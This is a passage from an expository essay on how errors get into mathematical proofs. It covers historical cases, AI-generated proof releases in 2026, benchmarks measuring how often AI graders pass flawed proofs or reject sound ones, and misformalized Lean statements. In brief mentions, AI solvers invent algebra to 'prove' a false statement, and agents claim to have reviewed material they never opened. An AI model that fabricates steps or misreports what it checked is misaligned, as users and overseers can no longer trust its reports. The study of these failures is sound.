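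The other error was worse, because the theorem was false. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that the main result of a 1989 paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false. Simpson could not show where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear which paper contained the mistake. Voevodsky and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky remained sure of this until the fall of 2013. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody pursued the matter. A counterexample is enough to refute a theorem, but it seems to convince people much faster if someone also finds the faulty step in the proof.

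Filling a gap can take far more work than writing the original step. Voevodsky cites a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, in which a colleague soon found a mistake in the proof of the first lemma. The replacement for one paragraph was 30 pages long and became public only in 1993.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was too large for anyone to check completely. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. Most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. According to an editors' foreword that Hales and colleagues quote, the reviewers checked specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case tested". This amounts to testing a sample. If the reviewers had picked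 100 assertions at random, finding no errors would rule out only an error rate above about 3 percent, by the 3/N rule used for software tests.

The referees who checked a proof of the Kepler conjecture for the *Annals of Mathematics* reportedly said they were "99% certain" it was correct. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with a caveat. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) says that the full proof, published elsewhere in 2006, appeared "without complete certification from the referees".

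The proof did have a gap. Its argument that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons without loss of generality was incomplete. Hales and colleagues found the problem while writing a more detailed version, and needed about 13 pages to complete the argument. Most of the other errors they list are minor. Hales's team completed a formal proof in 2014, so the reviewers were right about the theorem even though they had missed the gap.

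### AI-written proofs in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written about 372 open problems. The next day it withdrew three of them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on its construction.

One of the withdrawn manuscripts is about the algebraicity of Weil classes, a difficult question in algebraic geometry on which people have also made mistakes. In *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles*, Terasoma (2002) claimed a result on a related problem, then withdrew it ten days after posting it.

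OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and one outdated citation. Leech and colleagues call this normal for research mathematics. Counting the three withdrawals, OpenAI changed about 2.4 percent of the manuscripts almost immediately. The share with errors is probably much higher, because few people could have read much of the release by then. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the release came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves much for human readers to check.

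An earlier and smaller release, published by OpenAI on 1 August 2026, has received closer attention. It contains ten results, each with a chapter of prose and a Lean proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 reports by reviewers who had read individual chapters. None of the reports describes a confirmed, unresolved error in a main result. The Sienickis organized the review project and contributed to it, so they aren't independent of the reports they assess. Several of the reports cover only part of a chapter.

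The Sienickis sort a reviewer's doubts into four categories. A *confirmed error* requires a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample. An *unresolved gap* is a necessary step without enough justification. An *expository omission* is a missing calculation that a reader can restore without changing the claim. *Verification incomplete* means nobody has checked a step closely enough to judge it. These distinctions matter most for Chapter 8, which proves an inequality about the volumes of convex bodies. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several analytic passages were too compressed to verify. Neither found an error, and the Sienickis classify the chapter as incompletely verified.

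An early audit of Chapter 6 raised a false alarm. The chapter deals with games that two players repeat many times in parallel, and with how quickly their chance of winning every round shrinks. The audit reported that a condition in one lemma was reversed. The lemma seemed to require the average chance of success in the remaining rounds to be above a threshold, but the argument needed the chance of failure to be above it. If the chance of success is 0.99 and the threshold is 0.05, the chance of success is above the threshold but the chance of failure, 0.01, is not.

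The manuscript was right, and the auditors withdrew their objection after looking at the typeset page. There, a bar over one symbol shows that the condition is about failure, but the bar disappeared when software extracted the text from the PDF. The objection was plausible for the altered formula the auditors had, which may have a counterexample. Anyone who pastes a proof into a chat with an AI assistant runs the same risk, so comparing a disputed formula with the original helps before arguing about it.

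Specialists may not read such proofs closely either. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the researcher who had proved the best earlier bound for this problem wrote "I presume the proof is correct" and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version.

OpenAI's record without formal proofs is more mixed. In February 2026 it published attempts at the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five were probably correct, but one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

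### What makes a prose proof trustworthy

If readers skip steps and referees check samples, it isn't obvious why anyone should trust prose proofs. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that the trust comes from a social process: mathematicians read a proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use its result elsewhere, and confidence grows as the theorem survives. The three concluded that formal verification could never do for programs what proofs do for mathematics. The mathematician William Thurston later argued, similarly, that the reliability of mathematics doesn't come mainly from formal checking, and that what mathematicians produce is human understanding.

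The social process works best on results that people care about. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These are hypothetical points whose existence would badly disturb the expected pattern of the primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians posted simpler and simpler versions within weeks, one of them only three pages long. Each sound version supports the theorem even if the original manuscript has a gap. Most of the other 721 manuscripts are unlikely to get so much attention. Bryce Kerr, who wrote one of the new versions, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI model to explain the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself.

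Fukui cites Melvyn Nathanson's opinion that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics nevertheless credits the norms of research with keeping mathematics trustworthy and accuses OpenAI of disregarding them.

Voevodsky's false lemma went undetected through years of seminars and use, which is evidence against the idea that use exposes errors. But its applications all survived, as one would expect if mathematicians had tested the lemma's consequences more thoroughly than the lemma itself.

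Another view, a version of which the philosopher Jody Azzouni defended in 2004, is that a prose proof is good if it indicates a formal one. The author omits routine steps, but a competent reader could supply them until no step was open to dispute. The successful formalizations of the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture fit this view well. The view plausibly explains what a correct prose proof is, but it is less helpful to a reader who has to decide whether a particular proof is correct, because a proof can seem to indicate a formal one when it doesn't, as Fukui's manuscript did until Fukui tried to write the formal proof.

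Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, proposed a practical compromise in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). The author numbers every step, gives an explicit reason for it, and breaks any step that isn't obvious into smaller ones. The false argument about f′(0) might look like this:

1. f is increasing on some interval around 0.
   - 1.1. f′(0) > 0, by assumption.
   - 1.2. f′(x) > 0 for every x in some interval around 0, by 1.1 and ____.
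   - 1.3. f is increasing on that interval, by 1.2 and the mean value theorem.

Only the continuity of f′ could fill the blank, and nobody has assumed it. Lamport had a similar experience with a half-page proof in a respected topology textbook. He had once found an error in it, but couldn't see the error when he reread the proof years later. He found it again within minutes of starting to rewrite the proof in numbered steps. The format makes proofs longer, though, and an author can still give a bad reason for a step.

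Recent events have weakened the claim that people must read a proof before they can trust its theorem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. The next day two organizations behind Lean and its library certified the statement and the proof, before anyone had written the argument out for human readers. Fukui concludes that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social, but wrong about where the social process would lead. People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one and work out why the theorem is true.

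### How much a possible error should worry the reader

Suppose a proof has 200 steps, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1-0.999^{200} \approx 0.18.$$

If errors in different steps are independent, a careful author who gets 999 steps in 1,000 right will still make at least one error in about 18 percent of 200-step proofs.

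The 18 percent is the chance that at least one step of the proof is wrong, not the chance that the theorem is false. If nine out of ten wrong steps are repairable, the chance of at least one fatal error is $1-0.9999^{200}$, or about 2 percent. If 80 percent of theorems whose proofs fail in this way are true anyway, the chance that the theorem is false is only about 0.4 percent. The nine in ten and the 80 percent are invented, but Kempe's theorem, Voevodsky's lemma and the Kepler conjecture all show why a wrong step in a proof need not make the theorem false.

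The 18 percent figure also assumes that errors in different steps are independent, which is doubtful. An author who misunderstands a definition will probably make several wrong steps because of it. For the same average error rate, the errors are then concentrated in fewer proofs. An error in a shared construction can also spread across papers, as OpenAI's three withdrawals show.

But for some proofs, 18 percent is far too low. Every proof of a false theorem contains a fatal error. And when many people have tried and failed to prove a famous conjecture, their record is a better guide to the next attempt than a per-step error rate from ordinary papers. The reviewer of Fukui's magic square paper reasoned that claimed proofs of that result almost always contain a subtle mistake, and so declined to search for one and recommended Lean instead.

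In a dispute with an AI assistant, a user who finds a wrong step in a proof has refuted the proof as written, but the assistant may still be right that the theorem is true. Confidence in the theorem should fall back to roughly what it would have been without the proof, which may still be high.

Other evidence for the theorem can make the gap matter even less. One of OpenAI's August results refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when two groups can give rise to the same algebra. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a mathematician named Zhou, with some help from an OpenAI model, independently found a different counterexample. If OpenAI's proof had a fatal error, the conjecture would still be false as long as Zhou's argument holds. But Zhou found only one pair of groups, so OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of counterexamples would be open again.

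## How well people and AI systems find errors in proofs

A second reader can accept a proof that has a real gap (a false pass) or reject a sound one (a false alarm). A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 80 percent of the proofs in a set are flawed, someone who rejects them all without reading is right 80 percent of the time.

### Mathematicians judging short proofs

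In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs. Three of the proofs had clear mistakes. One of these, about primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, relied on the false claim that any number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that does too. For example, 21 leaves remainder 1, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3.

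All 12 mathematicians rejected all three flawed proofs. Of the 18 undergraduates, 9 accepted the first, 11 the second and 8 the third. Overall, they accepted flawed proofs 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

The mathematicians made no false passes in 36 judgments, but by the 3/N rule their true rate could still be as high as about 8 percent. That bound applies only to proofs like these, which were a few lines long, and not to long technical papers like the one with Voevodsky's false lemma.

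The other three proofs had no clear mistake. The mathematicians accepted one by 7 to 5, rejected another by 7 to 5, and divided evenly on the last. The proof with seven rejections was meant to show that if n² is a multiple of 3, so is n. It went from n² = 3x to n·n = 3x and concluded that 3 divides n. The conclusion follows because 3 is prime, but that step is nearly the whole theorem. Whether the rejections were false alarms depends on how much a proof has to spell out. Another of the proofs found the integral of 1/x by taking a limit. A mathematician who worried about what it assumed without proof still thought "it's probably valid".

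These mathematicians may have disagreed because some of them overlooked a problem, or because they had different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They showed 109 mathematicians one proof from undergraduate calculus, and opinions again differed substantially. They then told those who had accepted the proof why other mathematicians thought it invalid. Most didn't change their minds. If they had just missed the objection, hearing it should have persuaded many of them, so different standards seem the better explanation, though people also dislike reversing a judgment they have just given. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof.

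Mathematicians disagree much less often about conventional proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and found strong agreement except on a visual one and a computer-assisted one. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), apparently describing the same study, report that 62 percent accepted the computer-assisted proof and 39 percent the visual one, while over 98 percent agreed about each of the other three.

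Readers can correctly reject a flawed proof without finding the error. Weber (2008) describes an experiment in which 13 undergraduates judged a flawed proof in analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a sound mathematical reason.

The rate at which referees miss errors is hard to measure, because a journal learns of a missed error only if someone finds it later, and nobody knows how many remain. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) draws on errors that authors later corrected in their own papers. Such a collection shows what kinds of error get past authors, but it can't show how often referees accept a flawed proof.

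### How researchers test AI graders

Many benchmarks for AI graders consist of solutions that experts have already graded. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, which contains AI-written solutions to olympiad problems with grades from 0 to 7. Researchers who want a yes-or-no verdict usually count only a 7 as correct. The same paper describes an automatic grader that uses a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its grades correlate strongly with those of human experts (r = 0.93), according to *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), but can be less accurate on AI-written proofs.

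A grader whose grades correlate highly with the experts' can still pass flawed proofs. For example, if a grader added a point to every grade below 7, the correlation would still be almost perfect, but every proof that deserved a 6 would pass.

Other benchmarks label every step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that three AI models wrote to 80 recent competition problems. Fifty-two annotators labeled the 1,860 steps. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. A step counted as wrong if it depended on an earlier wrong step, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. By this standard, 42 of the 200 were correct.

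Researchers can also plant errors in sound proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) altered reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to make 48 flawed versions, each with known errors that should lower its score by a chosen number of points. Planting errors lets researchers control what they test, but as Pandit and colleagues point out, planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make naturally.

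All of these benchmarks depend on human graders, who sometimes disagree. The two experts who graded Ospanov and colleagues' solutions gave the same grade 58 percent of the time and were within a point of each other 85 percent of the time. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, pairs of graders agreed 93.7 percent of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7 percent on whether a solution contained incorrect logic.

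### How often AI graders are wrong

On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 passed 10 of the 158 flawed solutions (6.3 percent) and rejected 6 of the 42 correct ones (14.3 percent). Weaker models generally came closer to approving everything. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 41 percent of the flawed solutions and Llama 3.3 70B passed 84 percent, while each rejected only one correct solution.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested newer models on IMO-GradingBench and two similar collections, ProofBench and ProofArena. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The best result was 87.7 percent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its false-pass and false-alarm rates add up to about 25 percent. The worst was 76.6 percent, for the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B. The small models' extra mistakes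 were mainly false passes. (Naik and colleagues call a false pass a "false negative", so their terms need translating.)

False alarms, however, were the main problem in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), where models checked proofs written in a simple formal notation. DeepSeek-V3 reported nonexistent errors in all 247 correct proofs. GPT-5.2 did much better but still rejected 12 percent of them. Other models both rejected many correct proofs and missed many errors. DeepSeek-Reasoner, for example, accepted 28 of the 53 flawed proofs. A grader's error rates on olympiad solutions are therefore a poor guide to its rates on another kind of proof.

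Ospanov and colleagues measured how closely AI models' grades for proofs agreed with experts' grades. On the scale they used, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more heavily than small ones. The two experts scored 0.76 with each other. Every model scored below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, which nobody has for a new theorem, the best score was 0.53. Several models also graded too generously. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave over a point too much on average.

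Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used AI graders to score their system's proofs during the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The AI graders gave the proofs about 32 points out of 42, and a separate panel of models later gave about the same total. The official graders gave 30. The AI graders' extra points came entirely from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot.

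Newer models outperform GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and probably make fewer of these mistakes. AI systems have also found errors that people missed, as in Zheng's audit of the peer-reviewed fluid-dynamics proof. The audit doesn't show how many of the errors the model flagged were false alarms.

### Why errors get through

The undergraduates in Inglis and Alcock's study read for about as long as the mathematicians, but they spent 55 percent of their time on formulas, compared with 45 percent for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between neighboring lines more often, probably to work out why one followed from the other. Every formula in a proof can be correct even when one doesn't follow from another, and someone who checks only the algebra will miss that kind of error.

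Experts have a different weakness, which is that they can repair a step without noticing. For example, a reader thinking of polynomials may supply the continuity missing from the false step about f′(0) without seeing that the proof never assumed it. Inglis and Alcock note that mathematicians in Weber's study sometimes bridged a gap by trying examples or making an informal argument. Doing so can confirm that a step is true, but not that the author had a valid reason for it.

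AI graders also approve flawed proofs. In one case from Naik and colleagues, the model invented a justification that was missing from a proof and then approved the proof. In another, it repeated an invalid combination of inequalities almost word for word and marked it valid. The researchers found both kinds of error in all the models they tested.

Graders can also miss a claim that goes further than its proof. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, the author shows that two expressions are equal at a single point and then treats them as the same polynomial. The expressions x² and 2x, for example, are equal at x = 2 but are not the same polynomial. The annotators caught this error, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, missed it. The same model also approved a proof by cases that left out a case.

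Knowing what a proof is supposed to conclude can mislead a grader too. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Some AI solvers reached the requested conclusion by inventing algebra, such as assuming that polynomials in two variables have a property that holds only for polynomials in one. Nearly all the leading AI judges gave these solutions 0.9 out of 1. In another published problem, about connecting the points of a network with the least total weight, half of an "if and only if" statement is false. Strong solvers noticed and gave a counterexample, but some judges took off marks because the solvers had not proved what the problem asked for.

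There is only weak evidence that long proofs exhaust a grader's attention, though it seems plausible. In the *Stress-Testing* experiments, length made little difference for proofs of up to a few hundred simple steps, but it could still matter for a dense 60-page paper. A more basic problem with very large jobs is that agents often don't open everything they claim to have reviewed.

How easily errors are found also depends on the author's skill. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions. Similarly, wrong code patches are most likely to pass tests when a strong agent wrote them. So as AI authors improve, a grader whose abilities stay the same will probably miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

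### What raises detection, and what it costs

Having a model reason longer improves its checking more than taking a majority vote over several attempts. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for labeling steps rose from 61 to 75. The score combines the rates at which a model recognizes correct and wrong steps, and falls sharply if either is low. They also took the majority of up to 16 quick answers from the smaller gpt-oss-20B, which gave no meaningful improvement. Ospanov and colleagues found that a majority of 16 gradings agreed with experts only about 5 percent better than a single grading.

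Strong models are better at locating the first error in a proof when asked for a verdict on every step, instead of just the error's location. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52 to 63, and GPT-5's from 70 to 76. But Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45 to 34, perhaps because it can't judge individual steps well enough.

Naik and colleagues looked for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find errors it had missed. In one prompt, they told it to look for simple counterexamples to every lemma. In another, they made use of the tendency to repair errors silently by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if it had needed any real repairs. With twelve such prompts together, the model found at least 135 of 140 errors. With only the harshest prompt, which was to assume that the proof was wrong until convinced otherwise, it found only 108.

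These prompts also raised the rate of false alarms, which reached 37.3 percent for some of them. Naik and colleagues saw the same problem with an existing strict prompt that requires step-by-step grading. It brought false passes close to zero for most models, but GPT-5.2 rejected so many correct proofs that its balanced accuracy fell by 27 percent.

To reduce errors, the researchers checked each proof with 12 calls to a model, running one general prompt five times and seven other prompts once each. They accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. With this method, the open models they tested accepted fewer wrong proofs and rejected fewer correct ones. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5 percent with one call to 85.2 percent with 12.

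*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a stricter approach on harder proofs. Its agent caught all 10 flawed proofs in a set of 21, including some that ordinary prompts had accepted in every trial, but it passed only 8 of the 11 valid ones. With only 10 flawed proofs tested, the false-pass rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The agent rejected one of the valid proofs because it divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix whose definition allows zeros there. Human experts had accepted this step because matrices used in practice normally have no zeros on the diagonal. The rejection is a false alarm by the experts' standard, but a stricter reader might call the step a gap.

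The longer a sound proof is, the more likely a strict grader is to raise a false alarm. A grader that wrongly objects to 1 percent of sound steps, independently, will raise at least one false alarm in 87 percent of sound 200-step proofs. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because a grader that wrongly rejects one step will also reject the steps that depend on it. GPT-5 objected to 5.7 percent of correct steps on *Hard2Verify*. If those objections were independent, about 40 percent of solutions of average length would have had false alarms, but the actual figure was 14 percent.

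In another approach, Ospanov and colleagues had a model write the best case for each grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair those cases were. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and the average amount by which it overgraded fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. But Qwen3.5-27B went from giving 1.8 points too many to giving 1 too few, which probably means more false alarms. The method also requires a reference solution.

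People who ask for a counterexample can often check the answer themselves, an advantage that these scores don't measure. They can confirm or dismiss "step 4 is false for 21" in a few seconds, whereas "step 4 needs more justification" may start another argument. But a step can be unjustified without being false, and then no counterexample exists.

### What a grader's verdict is worth

Suppose a proof has a 0.7 probability of being correct before anyone checks it, and GPT-5 grades it with the error rates it had on *Hard2Verify*. Out of 1,000 such proofs, 700 are correct and 300 are flawed. GPT-5 passes 600 of the correct proofs and 19 of the flawed ones. The probability that a proof is correct is therefore 600/619, or 0.97, if GPT-5 passes it, and 100/381, or 0.26, if GPT-5 rejects it.

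| Grader | False passes, of 158 flawed | False alarms, of 42 correct | Probability after a pass | Probability after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 132 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was a worse grader than GPT-5 overall, but its rejections were stronger evidence. It approved nearly every correct solution, so the solutions it rejected were usually wrong. By the same reasoning, approval is stronger evidence when it comes from a strict grader. Llama approved almost everything, so its approval barely changes the probability that a solution is correct.

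The reliability of a pass depends as much on the share of solutions that were correct to begin with as on the grader. Only 21 percent of the *Hard2Verify* solutions were correct, so 10 of the 46 that GPT-5 passed were flawed. The error rates are also uncertain because they come from a few hundred solutions at most. GPT-5's false-pass rate on such problems could plausibly be from 3 to 11 percent, and its false-alarm rate from 7 to 28 percent. Solutions counted as correct only if every step satisfied strict annotators, so a solution they rejected may still have the right answer.

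A rejection is also more reliable than the reason given for it. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but correctly identified the first wrong step in only about 107 of them. Counting its six false alarms, it was right about the first error in about 69 percent of its rejections. A proof may therefore still have an error elsewhere even if its author shows that the step GPT-5 objected to is sound.

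## Formal proofs that establish a different statement

Unlike human and AI graders, a proof assistant such as Lean doesn't skip steps or fill gaps unnoticed, so the main doubt about a formal proof is whether it proves the intended theorem.

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, given the definitions it uses, barring bugs in Lean or a badly run build. The axioms rarely cause trouble, because most projects need only Lean's three standard ones and Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The statement and definitions are riskier, because a person or an AI model has to translate them from ordinary mathematics and Lean can't check the result against what the translator meant. A *misformalization* is a formal statement that means something different from the informal one.

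Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a short example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

Suppose a Lean statement says that $x^n+y^n=z^n$ has no solutions in the natural numbers when $n>2$. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The statement still compiles because Lean only requires it to be well formed. A proof of it wouldn't compile, so anyone who tried to write one would probably discover the mistake.

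A misformalization is more dangerous when someone can prove it. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a sorting function with a formal proof of correctness, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list is in order. The specification also has to require that each value occur as many times in the output as in the input. If it required only that the output contain the same values as the input, a function could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2.

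### How a translation goes wrong

| Kind of mistake | Intended meaning | Formal version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Fermat's Last Theorem for positive integers | The same for all natural numbers | False, because of 0 |
| Contradictory hypotheses | N is the smallest positive period of a sequence | No number below N, including 0, is a period | No sequence qualifies, so any conclusion follows |
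| Wrong quantifier or connective | Some odd number is a multiple of 4 | For some n, if n is odd then n is a multiple of 4 | True, because n = 2 isn't odd |
| Wrong type or definition | 3/2 = 1.5 | 3/2 = 1, with whole-number division | True, but a different claim |
| Default value | Balance minus withdrawal is at least 0 | The same, with natural numbers | Always true, because 2 − 3 = 0 |
| Weaker goal | Prove an inequality and find when equality holds | Prove the inequality | Easier than the original |

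A theorem that is missing a hypothesis covers more cases, and it is often, but not always, false in the extra ones. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional. They call the assumption essential, but the result holds in any vector space given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms.

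Extra hypotheses make a theorem weaker. If they contradict each other, the theorem is *vacuously* true because it applies to nothing. The period example in the table comes from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. N was meant to be the smallest period, so the formal statement required that no smaller number be a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so 0 always counts as a period and no sequence could meet the requirement. A prover could then derive any conclusion from the contradiction.

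Default values exist because a Lean function has to return something for every input. By convention, 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Experienced users know these conventions, but a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without any visible sign. Similarly, in the 3/2 example from *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026), Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers unless the writer specifies otherwise, so it rounds the quotient down.

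Some of these mistakes make a statement false, which usually blocks a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 benchmark problems with machine-checked faults, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Other mistakes make a statement too easy, which can let a prover succeed on the wrong problem. The AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 on a well-known list of Paul Erdős's problems, but in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

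### How often reviewers find mistakes

Careful experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand. After reviewing every statement in the collection, called AnnalsChallenge, they had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for remaining errors.

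The AI audits found nothing mathematically significant in 32 of the 50. In 11 cases (22 percent) they found a mistake in the formalization that the human review had missed. With a sample of 50, the true rate for work of this kind could plausibly be from 12 to 36 percent. The rate may be higher for harder subjects, because 36 of the 50 theorems were in the category that was easiest to state, out of five. Browning and colleagues fixed the mistakes before releasing the collection, and nobody has found another since.

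In the other seven cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false without it. One theorem about random polynomials fails for degree 2, and another needs a set to be nonempty. Browning and colleagues consider nearly all of these slips trivial. A specialist would supply the missing words automatically, but a formalizer who copies the theorem exactly ends up with a false statement. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) similarly had to add technical conditions that textbooks on statistical learning theory routinely leave implicit.

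FormalConjectures, a repository run by Google DeepMind, consists largely of problems that nobody had solved, so there is often no finished proof to expose a bad statement. By 2 October 2026, it contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, but the share of statements that were wrong could be lower, because some may have needed several fixes, or higher, because others may still be wrong.

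Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search the Lean statements in benchmarks for common faults. They ran them on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,300 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. Most warnings marked only possible faults, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. For 398, the programs produced a machine-checkable certificate of the fault. Half of the 398 came from one collection whose files used extra axioms, which can let a prover cite a claim instead of proving it. FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 certified faults among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 percent. The real rate is probably higher, because the programs can't detect a clear, provable statement that differs from the intended one.

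Proving a formal statement lowers the chance that it is a misformalization, because false statements can't be proved. Suppose 100 formal statements are meant to express known theorems, and 22 are wrong, as in AnnalsChallenge before the AI audits. To use an invented split, say 16 of the 22 are false and 6 are too weak. A perfect prover would prove the 78 faithful statements and the 6 weak ones, so about 7 percent of the proved statements would be wrong, compared with 22 percent of the original 100. By October 2026, outside teams had proved 40 of the corrected AnnalsChallenge statements.

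### Wrong specifications of verified programs

A formal proof about a program shows that the program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong in the same ways as a theorem's statement. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a human-written formal specification. With the help of three AI agents, they found arguably erroneous specifications for 80 of the tasks. CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

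In 48 of the 80, the writer had expressed the requirement wrongly in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 tasks, was to write "and" where the requirement needed "if … then". For a function that should return the square root of a positive number, the specification might require, for every input, that the input is positive *and* the output is its square root. No function can satisfy that, because some inputs aren't positive. In another 12 tasks, the writer had grouped parts of a formula wrongly. In 21, the writer had misinterpreted the English description.

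Attempting a proof exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. The agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs and proved that they met their specifications for 104 tasks, but the audit had marked 34 of these tasks as faulty. These 34 programs may still do what the English descriptions ask, but the proofs don't establish that.

### Lean code that covers part of a paper

A formal statement can be accurate without being the theorem that a paper advertises. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One manuscript presents a proof, in every dimension, of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the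 corollary an impressive result.

The papers and the code differ more in OpenAI's December 2026 announcement about four-dimensional spheres. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, so one exception would refute it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the formal theorem is the negation of the conjecture, and Lean accepted its proof, so the conjecture is false. OpenAI's six papers also claim, among other results, that there are infinitely many exceptions. According to OpenAI's release note, the formal theorem doesn't cover that claim. The Lean proof also uses a different argument from the lead paper's, so it doesn't check the paper's argument even where the conclusions agree.

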